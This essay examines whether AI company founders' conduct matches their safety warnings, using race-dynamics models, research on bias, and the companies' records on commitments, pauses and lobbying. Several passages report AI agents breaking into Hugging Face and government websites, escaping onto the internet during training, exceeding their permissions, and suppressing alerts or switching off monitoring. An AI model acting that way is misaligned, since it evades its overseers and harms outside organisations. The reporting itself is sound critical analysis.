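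Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a mathematical model of race dynamics in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI was founded. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster and take less care because its rivals might get ahead.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

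A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. It values winning instead of a rival at s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

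s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own safety level, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 2, which means capability can affect the score up to twice as much as caution can.

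| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse here because a team has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Real AI companies know a lot about one another's capabilities because they sell their models and publish their test results.

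A founder who enters the race because he can't bear to see a rival win does damage by adding another team and by bringing a high level of enmity with him. Musk's 2016 emails about DeepMind suggest an enmity (e) close to 1, the maximum in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They recommend instead that teams merge, build trust and agree on common aims.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner and no government. More importantly for the founders, all its teams want the same things and cut corners only because of the competition, whereas Amodei would say that Anthropic cares more about safety than its rivals do. Extra teams also do not always increase the danger. If skill matters much more than caution (a μ of 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with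 two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### The most optimistic founder decides

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have made the same discovery and the same decision. When war broke out he changed his mind, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, and Britain's atomic bomb project began.

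Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) include Rotblat's story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider cases in which any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. Each person wants only the common good and acts if he thinks the action would do more good than harm, but everyone's estimate contains some error. Even if all but one of them correctly judge the action harmful, it will still happen, because the person with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead.

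Suppose starting another AI company would do harm, with a value of −1, and people's estimates of this value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking the company would do good. If five people could start one, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them makes this mistake. This is true even though nobody in the example is selfish and their estimates are right on average.

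Bostrom and colleagues think that people in this position should be less willing to act than their own judgement alone would make them. These people could share their reasoning, take a vote, or defer to a law or an institution. Someone who can't consult the others could act only if he estimates the action's value at well above zero. In one version of the model, with errors of the same size in both cases, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could.

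Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. The founders might object to this, since their whole argument is that it matters who builds AI. But founders also make errors in estimating their own trustworthiness. If fifty people consider starting a careful AI company, the ones who do will tend to be those who overrate themselves most or think worst of the competition. Musk told his colleagues in 2016 that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible business advice, but a founder who follows it will think the case for entering the race is stronger than it is.

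If the leaders of all five frontier companies each thought their own company was the safest, at least four of them would be wrong. They may not all think this, and the argument doesn't require it. A founder only needs to be safer than the company he would overtake. Every leader except the one running the least safe company could truthfully claim to be safer than at least one other, and that leader could mistakenly believe the same claim just as firmly.

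*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that people treat the curse as affecting everyone, when agents who allow for it can largely avoid it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues’ concession that many of the people who acted alone in the past turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn’t. But that record offers limited reassurance about superhuman AI, because the world could survive a bad leak, while a single mistake about superhuman AI might be permanent.

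Any one company can also spoil an agreement that needs all of them. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies when one party can block an action as when one party can take it alone. If five companies must all slow down and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of deciding that this would be a mistake, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one refuses. This is one reason Amodei wants governments involved in the second step of his plan.

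### What the founders can say in reply

In the worked example, the founder does good only if he takes the lead, but a careful company can reduce the risk even if it is in second or third place.

One reason is that he can influence the rules. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He wanted OpenAI to give governments advice they could trust and to keep other developers honest by example, and he wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Leaders of frontier companies do seem to listen more to each other than to outsiders. Thousands signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but no frontier company announced one. When Amodei published an essay calling for pacing in September 2026, Altman promised within days to let in evaluators too. However, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between the letter and the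 essay, so Altman might have made the same promise if an academic had written it.

A founder with a frontier model can also study it. Amodei thinks that researchers can learn little about dangerous models from weak ones, and some experiments require control over the training, such as the one in which Claude learned from data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. But Anthropic ran its blackmail test on other developers' models as well as its own, so researchers can do some safety research on leading models that they didn't build. Embedded evaluators would give more outsiders access to such models.

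Finally, he can prove that customers will pay for caution. If a careful company makes money, its rivals can no longer claim that caution would ruin them. Anthropic has made money, but it is less clear that customers are paying for its caution, since many may choose Claude because it writes good code.

Suppose that these benefits remove 1.5 points of risk in the worked example, whether or not the founder ever leads. His entry then lowers the risk by half a point instead of raising it by 1 point. A late entrant may also add less than 3 points of risk, because a race between several strong companies is already fast, though he probably has less than a 25 per cent chance of winning it. Whether his entry makes the world safer depends on small differences between quantities that nobody has measured, and the founder is usually the one estimating them.

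### How well do people judge themselves?

Psychologists have found that people are poor at comparing their own biases with other people's. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they and the average American showed each of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75.

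Stanford students might really be less biased than most people, so the researchers asked another class of 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, but the students still rated themselves less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for the others. But they rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work will take. People eventually notice these faults in themselves, whereas a biased judgement feels like any other. In a further study, people who had rated themselves above average read how the tendency to see oneself as better than average could have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

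People tend to see bias more readily in other people's judgement than in their own, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Pronin (2007) attributes it partly to introspection. People look inward for signs of bias and find none, because bias mostly works unconsciously. A founder who honestly searches his conscience and finds no greed or ambition may therefore still be influenced by them without knowing it.

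The original samples were small, but the main result has held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments that repeated two of the original studies with 969 people. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by a standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. Unlike the Stanford students, they also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

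People flatter themselves even more about their morals. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 to 7. Participants gave themselves 6.10 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.30. Part of this gap could be reasonable, because people know less about strangers and may cautiously rate them nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the gap such caution could justify and counted the rest as irrational.

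| Kind of trait | Irrational self-flattery, in standard deviations | Share of the 270 people who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Morality (such as honesty and fairness) | 1.11 | 90% |
| Ability (such as competence and determination) | 0.79 | 81% |
| Sociability (such as warmth) | −0.02 | 50% |

So a founder's belief that he is more honest than his rivals may be even less reliable than his belief that he is cleverer. But the study measured opinions, not behaviour. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes the research on behaviour as inconsistent: in some experiments people who felt morally superior behaved no differently from everyone else, and in others they behaved better.

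It would be unwise to explain any founder's conduct by moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad, because the evidence for it is weak. If the effect were reliable, a founder who left a well-paid job over safety, or who warns the public every month, might feel that he has earned the right to cut corners. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. With a colleague, they had earlier tried three times to reproduce one of the best-known experiments, and failed. Journals also prefer to publish positive results. When Kuper and Bott corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019), they got an effect of 0.18 with one method and about zero with another.

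### Do these findings apply to AI executives?

None of these researchers tested AI executives. They mostly tested students and people recruited online, who had nothing at stake and only a few minutes to answer. Amodei and Altman have thought about their own position for years, and they have colleagues, critics and journalists to point out their mistakes.

But expertise doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. *Biases in ecological research* surveyed scientists, who know that bias is a problem and have methods for controlling it. They thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's in the same field. That gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers, and twice as large among men as among women. An AI executive is more like a senior scientist than one early in his career, and he also has billions of dollars at stake.

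So most AI company leaders probably overrate their own objectivity and goodness to some extent. But the studies describe averages and can't show that any particular leader is wrong. Nine out of ten people in Tappin and McKay's sample flattered themselves about their morals, and some of them were presumably very good people. Critics have blind spots too, and those who are certain that Amodei is deceiving himself should ask what they would conclude if they owned part of Anthropic or of a rival.

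### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

The case for a careful company can be sound even if it suits the founder. If Anthropic does reduce the risk, the reduction is no smaller because Amodei became a billionaire. His interest matters because it may have affected how hard he looked for mistakes in the argument. He can also be sincere while rationalising, since people who rationalise believe the reasons they give.

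One way to tell the difference is to see whether a founder accepts the same argument from somebody else. Sutskever and Brockman applied this test to Musk when they pointed out that he was asking for the kind of power he feared in Hassabis. The test may also help the founder himself. Across three large studies, *Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) found that people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, but the gap faded when they judged both at the same time. A founder could write down what he would need to see before trusting a rival with a dangerous model, then check whether his own company would pass.

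It also helps if he commits himself before he knows the result. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that careful people can't build AI safely. Both commitments suit a founder with a genuine reason, because someone who cares only about the outcome should be glad to let a safer company win. But neither contains a number or names an outside judge, so the founder decides whether the condition has been met.

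A founder's forecasts about his own company are easier to check. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. More than eight years later, Altman said that neither OpenAI nor anyone else had solved alignment. An honest mistake this large is understandable in a new field, but the case for OpenAI depended on its being better at safety than Google. A founder whose reason was genuine would have checked afterward whether that case still held.

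Rotblat helped to start the bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project. When Altman first wrote to Musk about starting an AI laboratory, he called it a "Manhattan Project for AI".

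## Has their conduct matched their warnings?

None of the five leaders has quit working on AI the way Rotblat quit working on the bomb. But leaders who fear AI and keep building it can still act on that fear by keeping their safety promises, holding back risky models, admitting accidents quickly and supporting laws that would restrict them. The four tests described earlier apply to each of these acts: what the leader or company gave up, whether outsiders can check the act, whether the company can reverse it, and whether events forced it.

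### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine others signed later. xAI, which Musk had just launched, did not sign. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises. Their record matters because six companies signed another voluntary accord there in September 2026.

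In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models, and answered them for each of the 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers each scored every company separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

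OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13. The table shows the four frontier companies that signed.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
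| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 questions | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

(Wang and colleagues also give the average for protecting weights as 17 per cent, which is what it comes to if Palantir scores zero instead of full marks.)

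These scores measure disclosure more than safety. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. But Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms stops anyone from detecting child abuse there. The researchers gave credit for good steps even when the company's other actions undercut those steps.

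The points also differ in what they reveal about a company's motives. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but this took little sacrifice because they also use that information to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let a government institute test their models directly. A company that cared only about sales would have less reason to do that, so this point is better evidence. But Google got the point for giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

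### Broken and rewritten promises

OpenAI made a much more specific promise in the same month. It said that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI cleverer than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported at the time, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20 per cent.

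The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), the pledged amount would equal 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. The pledge would have become easier to honour every year, yet OpenAI still seems not to have honoured it. Outsiders could not check until the people involved started to leave.

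Google and xAI have been late to keep promises but have not openly abandoned them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including all five frontier companies, signed another set of voluntary commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, said it would finish within three months, and took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, which it denied. Publishing a document takes so little effort that a delay of months suggests no senior leader treated it as urgent.

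Anthropic's change of mind is the hardest of these to judge. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, except in an extreme emergency. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Daily Sabah describes the policy as now having two columns, one for what Anthropic refuses to do whatever its competitors do, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone.

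Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its rivals raced ahead. The founders gave much the same reason for starting the company, and anyone who accepted it then should probably still accept it.

Chris Painter, who had read a draft of the policy, is policy director at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. He found the change understandable but worrying, because he took it as a sign that ways of measuring and reducing the risks weren't keeping up with the models. He also feared that, without sharp thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

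A blunter objection is that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and could have attached the condition then. It got credit for a stronger promise for more than two years, then withdrew that promise as its models approached the point where keeping it might hurt the company. But Anthropic did rewrite its promise in public, while OpenAI seems to have quietly ignored its own promise about computing power.

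Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would announce this and would still be more careful than the rival. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the time to get ahead. According to Daily Sabah, most people think this condition is nearly impossible to meet. Conditional promises have some value, because if every company made the same one and somebody could verify it, they would all have to act on it. Until then, a company can make such a promise without having to act on it.

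### Pauses and withheld models

In August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause covered the training that prepares models for release, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. One source told Reuters that about a quarter of the engineers who run OpenAI's production systems moved to security work that month.

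OpenAI's leaders might have acted sooner. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about lax security with the company's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). The complaints were mostly about how many employees could read confidential code and documents, which is a different problem from agents breaking out. But the five also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without properly checking the security of each change. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

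On 20 September, after the August security work, another agent got out onto the internet during a training run. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

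During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also alerted the maintainers of a widely used piece of outside software to a flaw in it. But OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, more than three weeks after it restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

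Both pauses followed an accident, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety first. They may deserve slightly more weight than most responses to an accident, because no law required them and OpenAI could have kept training while it patched its systems. But they were short. In June both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models every four to six weeks, so a company could lose 11 days without customers noticing much. OpenAI did get some public credit for pausing. When asked about its motives in September, a spokesperson pointed to a recent pause, according to the Los Angeles Times.

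Cancelling a release is more expensive. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) also mentions the cancellation. The cancellation was OpenAI's best act of restraint in 2026, because the company gave up revenue over a test result, before the model had hurt any customer. It also went against OpenAI's usual view that the safest course is to release AI widely and let society adapt. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared that approach to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts instead of stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

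Even so, a purely commercial company might have shelved the model too. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already facing investigations over agents that had done so. It is unclear how long the restraint will last. Inc. Russia (2026) reported in November that the release date of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, although OpenAI hadn't confirmed any link to the incidents.

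Anthropic also stopped some work after an accident, though the damage was smaller than at Hugging Face. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Meta may have shown restraint before any harm occurred. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, since companies could make such decisions themselves. One voluntary delay is weak evidence for that, because the public has only Zuckerberg's word for the reason, and companies often delay software because it isn't good enough yet.

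### Anthropic's acceleration

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR reached this conclusion after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that much of the acceleration came from using AI to improve AI. It saw no strong sign that anything would slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months.

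METR cautioned that the doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and may not apply to messier work. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better by comparison. METR's staff disagreed about some of this.

Anthropic broke no promise by speeding up, since it had committed to only one step on its own, letting in embedded evaluators. Most of the year that METR measured also came before Amodei's essay, so the doubling can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. If anything, METR's findings support his claim that AI is speeding up its own development. But they also show that the process he wanted the industry to slow down was running at double speed in his own company. He promised in November to take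 "as long as is necessary" over each model, but has not yet shown that he will.

Anthropic deserves some credit for making this known, because it invited METR in and gave it what METR called "unprecedented access" to internal data. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. However, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if one believes the danger is real, but it would also suit a company that only wanted to protect its lead.

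METR also found that the public version of a risk report Anthropic had issued in August understated the acceleration. This was its second complaint about Anthropic's reporting in six months. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR already thought the survey was too small, so even one answer could matter. Both mistakes apparently made AI's contribution look smaller than it was. They could easily be accidents, and Anthropic would have been unwise to invite METR back if it had been trying to hide something. Still, they are a good reason to let outsiders see the data behind a company's summary.

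### Admitting accidents

Hugging Face announced the July break-in on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had reported it, according to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten* (2026). But OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, a day after working out that they were probably responsible. In August it published a technical account and called the attack a "warning shot", and METR and Redwood published reports of their own. Hugging Face's investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, so even a company that didn't value candour might have disclosed its role early.

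OpenAI was slower to disclose accidents that had no such public victim. According to California's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The public learned in September from Transluce, an independent evaluation group, that the company's agents had hacked Australian and American government sites. A government needs to know about a breach promptly to protect the people whose data it holds, so such a delay does harm even when the breach was an accident.

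On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more cases.

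Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about how safely it tests its models. By his account, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but reported only 27 such incidents to the public. The higher figure is OpenAI's own count and includes incidents that were not attacks on anybody. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company in October, so OpenAI may not have disclosed much voluntarily. No court has ruled on any of this. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

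Bonta bases one accusation against OpenAI on the company's own report, from early October, that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The admission is evidence of sincerity because it put OpenAI at risk, and the company could have expected investigators to read it. Seeing the report used this way may also lead other companies to admit less. A state that wants candour would do better to punish concealing an accident more heavily than the accident itself.

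Other companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered incidents dating back as far as April. It came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when people had begun asking every company whether its agents had done the same. According to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

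A company that has disclosed few incidents may be more careful than OpenAI, or it may have searched less of its data. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the records, so it would be a mistake to rank Google, Meta and the others by how many incidents each has disclosed.

### Lobbying and political money

In May 2023 Altman told the United States Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon added that it had no plans to leave. TIME then published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. A company can want regulation and still object to a particular law, but OpenAI was trying to weaken a law that European legislators were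 about to vote on, while Congress had not drafted the rules it was asking for.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a better test. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, though no comparable federal law was expected. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said California should probably pass it, even though it would almost certainly have covered his own company, xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill.

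A milder successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules instead. According to KQED, the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. This may be because it counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or gets hurt. So Bonta had to sue under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

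The companies faced a similar choice in the summer of 2025, when the EU published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal is consistent with what Zuckerberg says about AI's dangers.

OpenAI's position has since moved towards Anthropic's. It now supports state laws with stricter safety standards than it used to accept, and its lobbyists have backed a bipartisan House bill that would put independent evaluators inside the leading companies, according to Dnews. These changes coincided with the accidents of 2026 and the state investigations. In October, 15 states were demanding answers about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From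 OpenAI*. By then, OpenAI would have found it difficult to oppose all regulation, whatever Altman believed.

Altman has also been open about how much regulation he wants. He told a Politico podcast in October that the world must accept some bad things from AI to get its benefits and keep power in people's hands. He would turn down a deal that guaranteed no large cyberattacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. He does not accept catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control. This explains some of the apparent inconsistency in OpenAI's lobbying, since a leader with these views would support rules to prevent extinction and resist many others. But that line is awkward to draw when the accident that caused widespread worry in 2026 was a cyberattack that began as a loss of control.

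Some of the political spending by AI company leaders conflicts with their speeches. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were among the first donors to Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants a single national framework and campaigns against politicians who favour strict state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donations don't prove anything about Altman. But Brockman, whose company asks for regulation, must know that defeating state laws leaves AI developers with very few rules until Congress passes a national framework.

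Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups, again in line with what Zuckerberg says. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. That was a small sum for the company, and Kinzinger would point out that it could help bring in rules that Anthropic can easily afford to follow. However, the donation also set Anthropic against an already hostile administration, something a company thinking only of the next few years' profits would probably have avoided.

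### Comparing the acts

No company has done anything that scores well on every test. METR's review of Anthropic scores best on outside verification, and Anthropic began arranging it before the summer's accidents were public. But it is unclear what Anthropic gave up, since a finding that its models are improving twice as fast may have embarrassed Amodei and pleased his investors. OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company has confirmed why it did.

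| Act | Cost to the company | Outside verification | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pledges computing power for safety research (2023) | Large if kept, but OpenAI reportedly never delivered it | None | No accident |
| xAI publishes its safety framework late (2025) | Very little | Anyone can read it | The promise made in Seoul |
| Anthropic endorses SB 53 (2025) | New reporting duties, though it already did much of this | The law is public | No accident |
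| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | None, as it removed a possible cost | Anyone can compare the versions | Competition |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August 2026) | About two weeks of that training, and engineers' time | OpenAI's own account | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic pauses evaluations and some training (August 2026) | Several weeks of that work | Anthropic's own account | Break-ins by its own models |
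| Meta delays a Muse model (2026) | Unknown | Zuckerberg's word | Concerns inside Meta |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September 2026) | 11 days | METR and Redwood found earlier flaws but had not verified the fixes | A second escape |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Sales of a new model | None | Internal tests, two months after the break-in |
| OpenAI reports that agents could switch off monitoring (October 2026) | Evidence for California's lawsuit | OpenAI's own account | Its review after the break-in |
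| Anthropic lets METR measure its progress (2026) | Embarrassment, perhaps offset by investors' interest | METR saw the data, but the public saw little of it | Expected acceleration |

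## What does the founders' record show about their character, and does it matter for safety?

For about half of the acts in that table, the public has only the company's word for what it did or why. How much the public should believe the company depends partly on its leader's honesty. The public knows more about Altman's honesty than about any other leader's, because his board fired him over it, two reporters spent more than a year investigating it, and Musk's lawyers questioned his former colleagues about it in court.

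### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Four of its six members voted to remove him: Sutskever, Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. In a short public statement that gave no examples, they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work.

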